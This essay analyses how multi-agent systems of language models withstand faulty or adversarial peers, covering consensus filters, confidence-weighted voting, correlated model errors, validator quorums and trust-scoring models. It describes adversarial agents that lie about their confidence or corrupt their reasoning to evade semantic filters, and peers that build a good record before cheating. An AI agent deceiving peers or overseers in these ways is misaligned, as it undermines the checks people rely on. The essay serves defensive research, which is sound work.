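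If all five thermometers are correct, the method's guarantee holds, because 22 lies within the range of correct starting values, 20 to 90. LeBlanc and colleagues consider this kind of validity reasonable where any value in the correct agents' range is acceptable. They give the example of sensors whose correct readings differ only slightly. The filter is therefore well suited to many measurements of the same thing, but poorly suited to a group in which one agent may have seen something the others haven't.

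Peer B's record has no effect on how the filter treats report 26. Suppose the report is a measurement, B is one of four neighbours and F = 1. The agent discards the measurement if it is the highest of the four and above the agent's own, or the lowest of the four and below the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent uses it in full. If B is the agent's only neighbour, the agent discards any measurement that differs from its own, so it can't be misled by B or learn from B.

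### From numbers to text

The theory of these filters assumes that each agent computes an average. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tests this assumption by recording the probabilities that language models state for a fixed proposition and working out the weight each model gives to its neighbours. Classical theory requires this weight to lie between 0 and 1 and to stay the same however the question is framed. The study reports that classical consensus breaks down in populations of language models.

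One remedy is to leave the filtering to ordinary code. Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that language-model agents could fail to agree even where theory guarantees that a convergent algorithm exists. Changing the temperature or allowing more rounds didn't fix this. Adding classical filters around the agents improved agreement, though how much depended on how robust the network already was. This fits the earlier result of Berdoz and colleagues, whose agents had no such filter and often failed to agree on a number even when none was faulty.

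Text is harder to filter than numbers because sentences can't be ranked from highest to lowest. A program can turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and discard the texts far from the rest. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tested this against attackers that gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning behind it.

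Xu and colleagues measured distance as an angle and accepted texts within about 37 degrees of the centre. One honest explanation in ten lay more than 57 degrees from the centre, while 90% of the attacks designed to evade detection fell within the accepted range. Honest agents word the same reasoning in so many ways that a small corruption doesn't stand out. When they imposed a stricter output format, the honest answers were about twenty times closer together and the corrupted ones were easier to distinguish. A designer who wants to filter text by distance should therefore restrict the format first.

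### Weighting answers by confidence

An agent can rank answers by how likely they are to be right instead of measuring distance. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* proposes confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). Every agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher than its own. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie.

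The confidence can come from the model's own statement or from a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations.

In the main experiment, six of the seven agents (85.7%) counted as Byzantine. With the probe, in a network where every agent heard from every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3% to 100%, both on school mathematics problems and on questions about which requests are safe to answer. With stated confidence, the share rose from 70% to 90% on the mathematics problems, but only from 26% to 30% on the safety questions.

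This is possible despite the classical bound of at most two faulty agents among seven, because the bound applies to agents that may do anything, and these "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models. For instance, GPT-3.5 Turbo was used as the faulty model alongside GPT-4o mini. The weaker models tried to answer and gave their confidence as the prompt asked. The "attacks" consisted of placing them at different points in the network.

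The faults were mild. In the mathematics test with stated confidence, 70% of the first answers were right although only one agent in seven was honest. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six faulty ones must have been right about 65% of the time.

In the tests with the probe, exactly one agent in seven started with the right answer. The experimenters had picked ten questions per task that separated the strong model from the weak one, so the method only had to find the strong one. The tests are useful evidence that the method can tell good models from poor ones, but they don't guarantee that it protects against an agent that lies about its confidence. The probe also needs access to every agent's internal activations, which an opaque peer doesn't provide.

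### Letting the receiver do the scoring

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes a method that ignores what a peer claims about itself. In Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, each agent scores the answers it receives:

1. Every agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer, without any score, to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself, compare the two solutions and return a number.
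4. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and either revises its own answer or keeps it. It then scores the result.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 1, it discards only the answer that scored 0.2. With F = 3, it discards all its neighbours' answers except the one that scored 0.9. The agent can discard only answers that score lower than its own, whereas in W-MSR it can discard values on either side of its own.

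The experiment compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents. Four agents used a strong model and two used a weaker one. The seventh was an adversary that replied with a stored answer to some other question and always reported a confidence of 1. All the groups ran for six rounds with F = 3. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents, before and after they communicated, in networks where every agent received messages from every other agent. The last row is a separate test with four strong agents and three adversaries.

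| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500, full set | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

On the commonsense questions, one liar cut the honest agents' accuracy under CP-WBFT to about 17%, or five right answers in 30. This follows from the rule, because no honest agent can exceed a claimed confidence of 1. With only 30 questions the percentages are rough, but a fall of more than 50 points is too large to be chance, and the same pattern appears on the larger sets.

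The test was much easier for SAC because the adversary relied mainly on claimed confidence, which SAC's agents never look at. They only had to spot an answer to the wrong question, which is easy to recognise. The adversaries used only this tactic, and a plausible answer with one hidden mistake would have tested the scoring far more severely.

SAC also did more to prevent harm than to improve answers. On MATH-500, it raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, however, communication lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 100% to 93%. Running SAC with seven agents for six rounds also takes 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

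### A guarantee that depends on the receiver

In (F + 1)-robust networks, SAC guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable peer. The receiving agent assigns the scores itself, so the guarantee does not ensure that the answers are right.

Suppose a weak agent in the group of seven has made a mistake and scores its own wrong answer 0.9. It scores three of the strong agents' correct answers 0.2, the fourth 0.3, the adversary's answer 0.5, and the other weak agent's answer, which has the same mistake, 0.9. With F = 3, it discards three of the four correct answers. Every answer it keeps scores above 0.2, as the guarantee requires, but the model is then prompted to prefer the high-scoring answers, which are wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* acknowledges that an overconfident agent can keep its wrong answer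 in this way.

The guarantee can also fail outright. Suppose the weak agent recognises that its own answer is poor and scores it 0.1, the adversary's answer 0.3 and the four correct answers 0.9. The filter never removes an answer that scores at least as high as the agent's own, so it keeps the adversary's answer even though every reliable answer scored far higher. The published proof does not account for this rule and assumes the filter always removes the lowest scores. The guarantee does hold when the receiving agent is reliable, because its own answer is then one of the reliable answers. The damage here is probably small, since the model still receives the scores and is instructed to prefer the answers at 0.9.

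The network condition, (F + 1)-robustness, ensures that after every agent has discarded up to F neighbours, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, but it doesn't ensure that this agent is reliable.

The method is therefore most useful to an agent that can recognise a good answer but might not have found it alone. It helps little if the agent could easily have found the answer itself, and an agent that cannot recognise a good answer may filter out the peers it most needs.

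### Which team structures withstand a faulty agent

Most teams of language models run without such a filter, and how much a bad peer can harm them depends on how they pass work to each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared three structures. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to each other. In a hierarchical team, agents report to one above them and may also talk among themselves.

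The experimenters took two existing systems of each kind, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and made one agent faulty at a time. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or altered its messages before they reached the other agents, by default changing a fifth of the lines. They did not warn the other agents. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic puzzles, translating and judging which of two texts was better, all scored from 0 to 100.

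| Structure | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.5 points |
| Flat | 10.5 points |
| Linear | 23.7 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work and can notice when one is wrong. In a linear team, the next agent usually sees only one version. The three structures ranked in the same order with both models and both ways of introducing errors.

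However, the comparison covers only two systems per structure, and they differ in more than structure. One linear system and one flat system were tested only on code, where a faulty agent lowered scores most (22.6 points, against 4.7 for translation). Both hierarchical systems were tested on all four tasks, so some of the gap may come from the mix of tasks.

More importantly, the faulty agent in a hierarchical team was always below the top, such as a debater whose work a judge reviewed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge is faulty. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* gives some idea of the risk in a network where six agents communicate only through a seventh at the centre. With the probe, all seven ended with the right answer when the strong model was at the centre, but only 29% did when a weak model was there.

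In the coding task, corrupting more of an agent's messages did more harm than putting more errors into each message, and code that ran but did the wrong thing did more harm than code with broken syntax. A few teams improved when the experimenters injected errors, including one debating system that gained up to 12.1% on judging texts.

Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. They told every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector agent that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, the defences together recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent.

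## Errors that several peers share

Voting and filtering both favour whatever most peers report. This works well if the peers make their mistakes independently. Peers that use the same data or had the same training can all be wrong at once, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent peers.

Suppose five reviewers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and an agent adopts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

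10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942, or 94.2%.

If the reviewers always err together, the agent is hearing one opinion five times, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Most real groups are in between. Suppose one question in ten misleads every reviewer, and the reviewers err independently on the rest, so that each is right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 89% of the time. Even a thousand reviewers would barely improve on that, because the majority is always wrong on the misleading questions and so can't exceed 90%.

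### Four peers against B

Suppose B's report 26 says that a machine part is sound, while four other peers say it is cracked. The agent thought both equally likely beforehand, and each of the four is right 80% of the time. One of their votes multiplies the odds of a crack by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so four independent votes raise the odds to 4⁴ = 256 to 1. If the four always err together, the last three votes add no information and the odds are only 4 to 1.

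The agent must set B's own report against this. B was right in 18 of its first 20 reports (90%) but in only one of the last five (20%). The table gives the odds that the part is cracked, assuming that B's errors have nothing to do with the others':

| B's accuracy now | The four err independently | The four always err together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 to 1 | 4 to 9 |
| 20% | 1,024 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

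(On a yes-or-no question, a peer that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite of what it reports, so B's report makes the odds of a crack worse for B in the bottom row.)

If the four are independent, the agent should reject report 26 whichever estimate of B's accuracy is right. If they err together and B is as accurate as it used to be, the probability that B is right and the four are wrong is 9/13, or about 69%.

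### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, engineers use separately written versions of a program and hope that the versions' errors will be independent. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this. Twenty-seven students at two universities each worked from the same specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

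The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, and used a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

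Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so having different teachers didn't help much.

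Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, careful testing reduces the number of errors but raises the proportion that several programs have in common.

The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. A program counted as failing a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same case with different outputs, which a vote might have exposed. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The study concluded only that voting between versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, which doesn't make it useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental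 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. The gain in reliability depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

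### Language models that make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If the models guessed |
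|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but on HELM, high accuracy was more strongly associated with agreement. Agreement there was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An agent that picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get a less independent panel than it expects.

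Models' names are not enough to tell which ones are alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Accurate models also fail mostly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models shares a wrong answer to a question with how often the remaining models do. This is a better test of whether two models resemble each other, but an agent counting votes is misled just as much by shared errors that come from the question as by those that come from the models.

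More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that when models failed on its legal questions, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the study's view that the group collectively had the answers.

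Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If n forecasters are equally good and every pair has an error correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three forecasters with r = 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and with r = 0.2 about 2.1. Some of the correlation comes from the events, since an unlikely outcome surprises every forecaster.

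The overlap in errors also varies by task. On 500 everyday calculations, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of only about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' patterns of success and failure. These correlations measure whether two models failed on the same problems, even if their wrong answers differed. Peer pressure can increase the overlap when agents see each other's answers before settling on their own.

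Shared errors weaken checking as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, this method overrated less accurate models because it counted wrong answers as correct when both models had made the same mistake.

### A valid quorum for an invalid action

Suppose an operator proposes giving a service account write access to a live system, and seven validators examine the request. Each signs its vote, replies on time and sends the same message to everyone. A quorum approves the change, but it breaks a rule meant to keep two parts of the system separate. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses how such epistemic faults affect a vote.

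They add two numbers to the familiar N (validators), f (Byzantine validators) and q (votes in a quorum):

- e is the largest number of protocol-following validators that endorse the same invalid action.
- u is the largest number of protocol-following validators that fail to support a valid action, for instance because they reject it by mistake or run out of time.

Each property then has its own condition:

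- Validity (no invalid action gets a quorum): q > f + e
- Agreement (no two conflicting actions both get one): 2q − N > f
- Liveness (a valid action can get one): q ≤ N − f − u

The condition for agreement is the usual rule that any two quorums share a correct agent. Epistemic faults don't affect this condition, because a mistaken validator still votes only once. They do affect validity, where a mistaken vote counts as much as a malicious one.

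With N = 7 validators and f = 2 Byzantine, the classical quorum is 5. Suppose three of the five protocol-following validators share one error. Their votes and those of the two Byzantine validators are enough to certify an invalid action. The two validators that judged correctly cannot stop it, and the signatures and vote count look valid.

The table shows what happens if the designer changes the quorum or adds a validator, with f = 2 and u = 0 throughout:

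| N | q | e | Validity | Agreement | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 | fails | holds | holds |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | holds | holds | fails |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | holds | holds | holds |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | fails | holds | holds |

Raising the quorum to six protects validity, but the two Byzantine validators can then block every decision by staying silent. An eighth validator solves the problem only if it doesn't share the error. If it does, e rises to 4, and those four votes plus the two Byzantine votes again give the invalid action a quorum.

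He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee validity if errors can take any form. The same votes could arrive whether or not the action is valid, so a rule that accepts the valid action must also accept the invalid one. The designer therefore needs either a check on the action itself or some evidence that e is small.

That evidence is hard to get. The bounds e and u hold only with a stated probability and for the kind of task on which someone measured them. Pairwise figures such as those of Kim and colleagues aren't enough to calculate e. For example, three validators could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three could then be wrong together in an eighth of cases, as full independence would imply, but the same pairwise figures also allow a quarter of cases or none.

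### Counting causes instead of votes

An agent that doesn't know how often its peers fail together may still know where they get their information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) uses that knowledge to define the *structural epistemic cut*, the smallest number of upstream causes that together reach enough reviewers to decide the outcome. A cause might be a stale data source, a broken tool or a fault in one reviewer alone.

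Suppose an action needs three approvals from five reviewers. If three of them read the same stale data source, that source alone can mislead enough reviewers to approve the action, so the cut (the smallest number of faults that can cause a wrong approval) is 1. If only two read it and the reviewers share no other causes of error, a second fault must mislead a third reviewer, so the cut is 2. If they share no causes of error, the cut is 3.

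Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the cut, because the three who read the stale source can still decide alone. In this example, either requiring four approvals or giving one of the three a separate source would raise it from 1 to 2.

One of He and Yu's test cases shows why reviewers' sources can matter more than which models do the reviewing. An agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while the network log and the database's own records show activity. Three different models that all read the monitoring report have no sign that anything is wrong. But if three copies of one model each read a different source, the two that see activity have a good chance of outvoting the one that reads the false report.

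He and Yu simulated the effects of sharing evidence and sharing a model, using corrupted evidence and a two-of-three approval rule. Three different models with the same evidence approved unsafe actions in 96.8% of runs. Three copies of one model with separate evidence did so in 6.7% of runs, as did three different models with separate evidence.

These results follow almost directly from the set-up. The "models" were random number generators with preset error rates, and the only faults in the comparison were in the evidence. A fault in the model would have affected all three copies, whatever evidence they read. The simulation therefore shows that varying the models doesn't protect against bad shared evidence, but it can't show whether varying the models or the evidence is worth more in practice. The measured overlap between real models is a reason to vary both.

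*The Honest Quorum Problem* and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* are theoretical preprints by the same two authors, and neither reports results from real language models. An earlier preprint, He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), does report a prototype test, in which unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3% with a varied panel. That panel also used weighted votes and vetoes, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from variety.

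The accuracy of the cut depends on how well the agent knows the dependencies. If two reviewers must both approve and each queries a different service, the cut appears to be 2, but it is actually 1 if both services read the same database. Discovering a shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it, so an incomplete list of shared causes can make a group look safer than it is. He and Yu recommend treating unknown sources as shared, which for opaque peers may mean most sources.

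In the three-of-five example, the two reviewers with fresh data are in the minority. An agent that trusts peers less when they disagree with the majority would therefore trust the two correct reviewers less.

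## Scoring a peer by its track record

An agent can judge a peer better by whether the peer's earlier reports turned out to be right than by whether it agrees with the majority. If the agent learns which reports were right, it can count them and estimate how often the peer will be right in future.

### Counting right and wrong reports

The usual way to turn such counts into a probability is the Beta model. It assumes that the peer has a fixed but unknown reliability x, the probability that any one report is right. Before the first report, the agent considers every value of x between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After m right reports and n wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives each value of x a probability density proportional to

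x^m × (1 − x)^n

This curve is a Beta distribution. Its mean, called the posterior mean, is the probability that the next report will be right:

(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

The uniform prior has the same effect as one right and one wrong report received in advance. Peer B was right in 18 of its first 20 reports, so its score after those reports is 19/22, or about 0.86. After 25 reports, it has 19 right and 6 wrong, so its score is 20/27, or about 0.74.

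The mean doesn't show how much evidence there is. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) compares one good outcome in two interactions with 100 good outcomes in 200. Both records have a mean of 0.5, but the probability that the peer's true reliability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is about 30% for the short record and over 99% for the long one. Two more successes would raise the first peer's score to 0.67, but the second's only to 0.505.

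More reports usually narrow the curve, but conflicting ones can widen it. B's last five reports raised the standard deviation of B's curve from 0.072 to 0.083, so the agent is now less certain how reliable B is.

It should also doubt the Beta model, because given B's first 20 reports, the model puts the chance of four or more errors in the next five at about 1 in 200. The score of 0.74 depends on the assumption that B's reliability hasn't changed.

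### Forgetting old reports

If peers can change, recent reports should count for more. The simplest method multiplies the weight of every earlier report by a fixed factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.8, B's report 25 has weight 1, report 24 has 0.8, report 23 has 0.64 and so on. B's right reports then add up to 2.19 and its wrong ones to 2.79. With the prior kept at full weight, the score is

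(2.19 + 1) / (2.19 + 2.79 + 2) ≈ 0.46.

The table gives B's score for several factors. The second column shows 1 / (1 − factor), the total weight that a record approaches as it grows.

| Factor | Greatest total weight | After 20 reports | After 25 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | unlimited | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
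| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The factor made little difference while B was doing well. After the five later reports, it determines whether B looks like a fairly good peer or a bad one.

An agent that forgets old reports too quickly underrates reliable peers. With a factor of 0.8, even a peer that has never been wrong cannot score above 6/7, or 0.86, and a single error lowers its score to 0.71. An agent that forgets too slowly keeps trusting a peer that has started to fail. If a peer sends 100 correct reports and then only wrong ones, its score falls below 0.5 at the fourth wrong report with a factor of 0.8, but only at the 101st without forgetting.

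The right factor therefore depends on which of the two mistakes does more harm, and on how often peers change compared with how often they report. An agent seldom knows the second in advance. Wang and colleagues propose adjusting the factor automatically. The agent treats a peer's past record as advice about the peer's present behaviour, and relies on it less when the record predicts badly. Wang and colleagues report accurate estimates in simulations of agents that change often. But they assume that rewards and penalties don't affect a peer's trustworthiness, which excludes peers that adapt their behaviour to the scoring.

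### Asking others about a peer

An agent with little experience of a peer can ask others about theirs. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a trust model in which the agent first estimates a peer's reliability from its own dealings with that peer. It then calculates its confidence, the probability that the peer's true reliability lies within a set margin of the estimate. If its confidence is below a chosen minimum, the agent consults third parties, allowing for the fact that they may be wrong.

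If the advisers were all truthful and the peer treated everyone alike, the agent could add their counts to its own. But counts are easy to inflate, and an adviser can gain influence just by claiming more experience. In one of Teacy and colleagues' examples, an agent combines evidence whose mean is 0.66 with a report whose mean is 0.5. The combined mean is 0.61 if the report claims about 400 interactions and 0.51 if it claims about 10,000.

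TRAVOS therefore discounts each report before adding it:

1. The agent converts the adviser's counts into a Beta distribution with mean E and standard deviation σ. It notes which of five equal ranges (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) contains E.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions on which this adviser gave an estimate in the same range, about any peer, and counts how its own dealings with those peers then turned out.
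3. It forms a second Beta distribution from these outcomes. The share of that distribution inside the range is ρ, the probability that the adviser's estimate is accurate.
4. It moves the adviser's mean and standard deviation towards those of a uniform distribution, 0.5 and about 0.289. The new mean is E′ = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5), and the new standard deviation is σ′ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289).
5. It converts these back into counts and adds them to its own. The count of right reports is E′²(1 − E′)/σ′² − E′ − 1. The count of wrong ones follows from the same formula with E′ and 1 − E′ exchanged.

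Suppose an adviser says that B was right 90 times in 100, so that E is 0.89 and σ is 0.031. The weight of this claim depends on what happened after the adviser's earlier estimates of 0.8 or more:

| Earlier outcomes | ρ | Counted as right | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.68 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Even 100 reports from a good adviser count as only about 11, and 100 from a new adviser count as little more than one. Step 4 adjusts the standard deviation instead of scaling the counts, so large claims shrink proportionally more than small ones.

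Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, which assumes that most advisers are accurate and ignores those who deviate far from the average. The simulated market had 101 providers, with reliabilities spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 advisers. Some advisers were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by reporting 1 minus their true estimate. The agent had no experience of the providers, so it relied on the advisers alone.

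Whenever any advisers lied, TRAVOS's average error was never higher than the Beta Reputation System's. TRAVOS's error fell as the agent gained experience of the advisers, while the Beta Reputation System's stayed constant because that system doesn't learn from past reports. Both did better than assuming a reliability of 0.5 for everyone when 10 of the 20 advisers lied, but worse when all 20 did, though TRAVOS was less far behind. The Beta Reputation System did slightly better than TRAVOS when every adviser was noisy and the agent had dealt with each fewer than 10 times. The noise averaged out to zero, so dropping the outliers worked well.

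In a further test, the agent also had its own experience of the providers. When half the advisers lied and the agent had only 10 past dealings with each, its estimates could be worse with their advice than without it. Teacy and colleagues say this effect disappeared with 20 dealings.

The liars in these simulations lied every time, which made them easy to learn about. An adviser that was honest about most peers and lied only for a friend would still have a high ρ when it lied for the friend. TRAVOS also assumes that peers don't change, and Teacy and colleagues call this assumption unsafe in many cases.

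### Opinions that include uncertainty

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, puts the amount of evidence into the score itself. An opinion about a statement such as "B's next report will be right" consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With p observations in favour and n against,

b = p / (p + n + 2), d = n / (p + n + 2), u = 2 / (p + n + 2).

B's first 20 reports give the opinion (0.82, 0.09, 0.09), and all 25 give (0.70, 0.22, 0.07). Without any reports, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). Belief plus half the uncertainty equals the Beta mean, so the change of notation loses no information.

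To combine independent opinions, the agent adds the observations behind them. To use someone else's opinion, it applies a discounting operator. If the agent's opinion of an adviser is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and the adviser's opinion of the peer is (b₂, d₂, u₂), the result is

(b₁b₂, b₁d₂, d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂).

The agent keeps the adviser's belief and disbelief in proportion to its own belief in the adviser, and everything else becomes uncertainty.

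In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty: Evidence-Based Subjective Logic*, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) object that this discounting operator multiplies opinions while the combining rule adds evidence, which makes the two inconsistent. In their example, Alice's opinion of Bob as an adviser is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities on Monday and again on Tuesday, and forms the independent opinions (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). If Alice discounts each opinion and then combines them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If Bob combines them first and Alice discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The two results should be the same because they are based on the same evidence.

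They also show that almost all of the adviser's evidence can be lost. Suppose an adviser has been right 18 times out of 18, which gives the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) about it. It reports a million successes by some peer and no failures. The operator returns almost exactly (0.9, 0, 0.1), which is equivalent to 18 observations, the same amount of evidence as there is about the adviser. The result would hardly change if the adviser had seen only ten thousand successes.

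The replacement discounts evidence by multiplying the adviser's observation counts by a fraction g between 0 and 1. The agent chooses g from its opinion of the adviser, for instance by using the belief component. Bob's opinion rests on 6 observations for and 12 against on Monday, and on 3.3 for and 1.3 against on Tuesday. With g = 0.6, Alice counts a total of 5.6 for and 8 against, and her opinion is (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) whether she discounts before or after combining the two days.

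But the new rule can make an agent too confident in an adviser's report, which the old rule avoided. If an agent has g = 0.9 for an adviser that claims a million successes, the agent counts 900,000 of them and becomes almost certain. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) requires that an agent never believe a report more strongly than it believes the reporter. The evidence-based operator violates this requirement, while the standard operator satisfies it but fails another of the paper's requirements.

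The choice depends on what the agent doubts. If it thinks some of the adviser's observations are worthless but the rest are sound, a large number of observations should still convince it, as under the evidence-based rule. If it fears the adviser invented the whole report, a large number of claimed observations shouldn't reassure it, and the limit that Cerutti and colleagues set is safer. Škorić and colleagues leave the choice of g open and acknowledge that experiments can't prove which method is right, because there is no known correct answer to compare the results with.

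### Ways to defeat a score

A peer that knows how an agent keeps score can exploit the scoring, for example by doing many small tasks correctly to win a large one and then cheating on it. Suppose the peer completes 50 jobs worth €10 each and then takes a €10,000 payment without doing the work. Its score is 51/52, or 0.98, just before the theft and still 0.96 just afterwards. Giving older jobs less weight wouldn't have helped, since all the recent jobs went well.

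Weighting each job by its value corrects the second figure but not the first. Teacy and colleagues assume that all the interactions in a record involve similar obligations, and recommend assessing different obligations separately. Had the agent done this, it would have seen that it had no record of the peer on large jobs. That would have prevented false confidence, but it wouldn't have shown whether the peer was honest. The agent can also raise the value of the jobs gradually. This limits each loss to a modest multiple of what the peer has already handled, but a patient peer can still build up to a sum worth stealing.

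A peer can exploit forgetting by alternating between good and bad phases. With a factor of 0.8, ten right reports in a row give any peer a score of at least 0.78, even if the thousand reports before them were all wrong. Without forgetting, a peer that alternates between 50 right and 50 wrong reports eventually scores near 0.5, which describes neither phase. An agent can keep one score with a short memory and one with a long memory, and act on the lower. For B, the scores are 0.46 and 0.74, so the agent would use 0.46. The agent will still trust the first few wrong reports of each bad phase, and a peer whose fault has been repaired will take a long time to regain trust. A model in which the peer switches between a good and a bad condition handles such phases more directly.

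A peer with a bad record can also discard it by returning under a new name. Under a uniform prior a newcomer scores 0.5, which is higher than B's current score with a forgetting factor of 0.8, so B would gain by doing this now. The agent can start newcomers lower, for example at 0.2 with a prior equivalent to one right and four wrong reports, and few peers would give up an established name for that. But honest newcomers also start with the low score, and they can never improve it if no one gives them work. Requiring a deposit or a verified owner makes new names expensive, but doesn't stop someone who can afford them.

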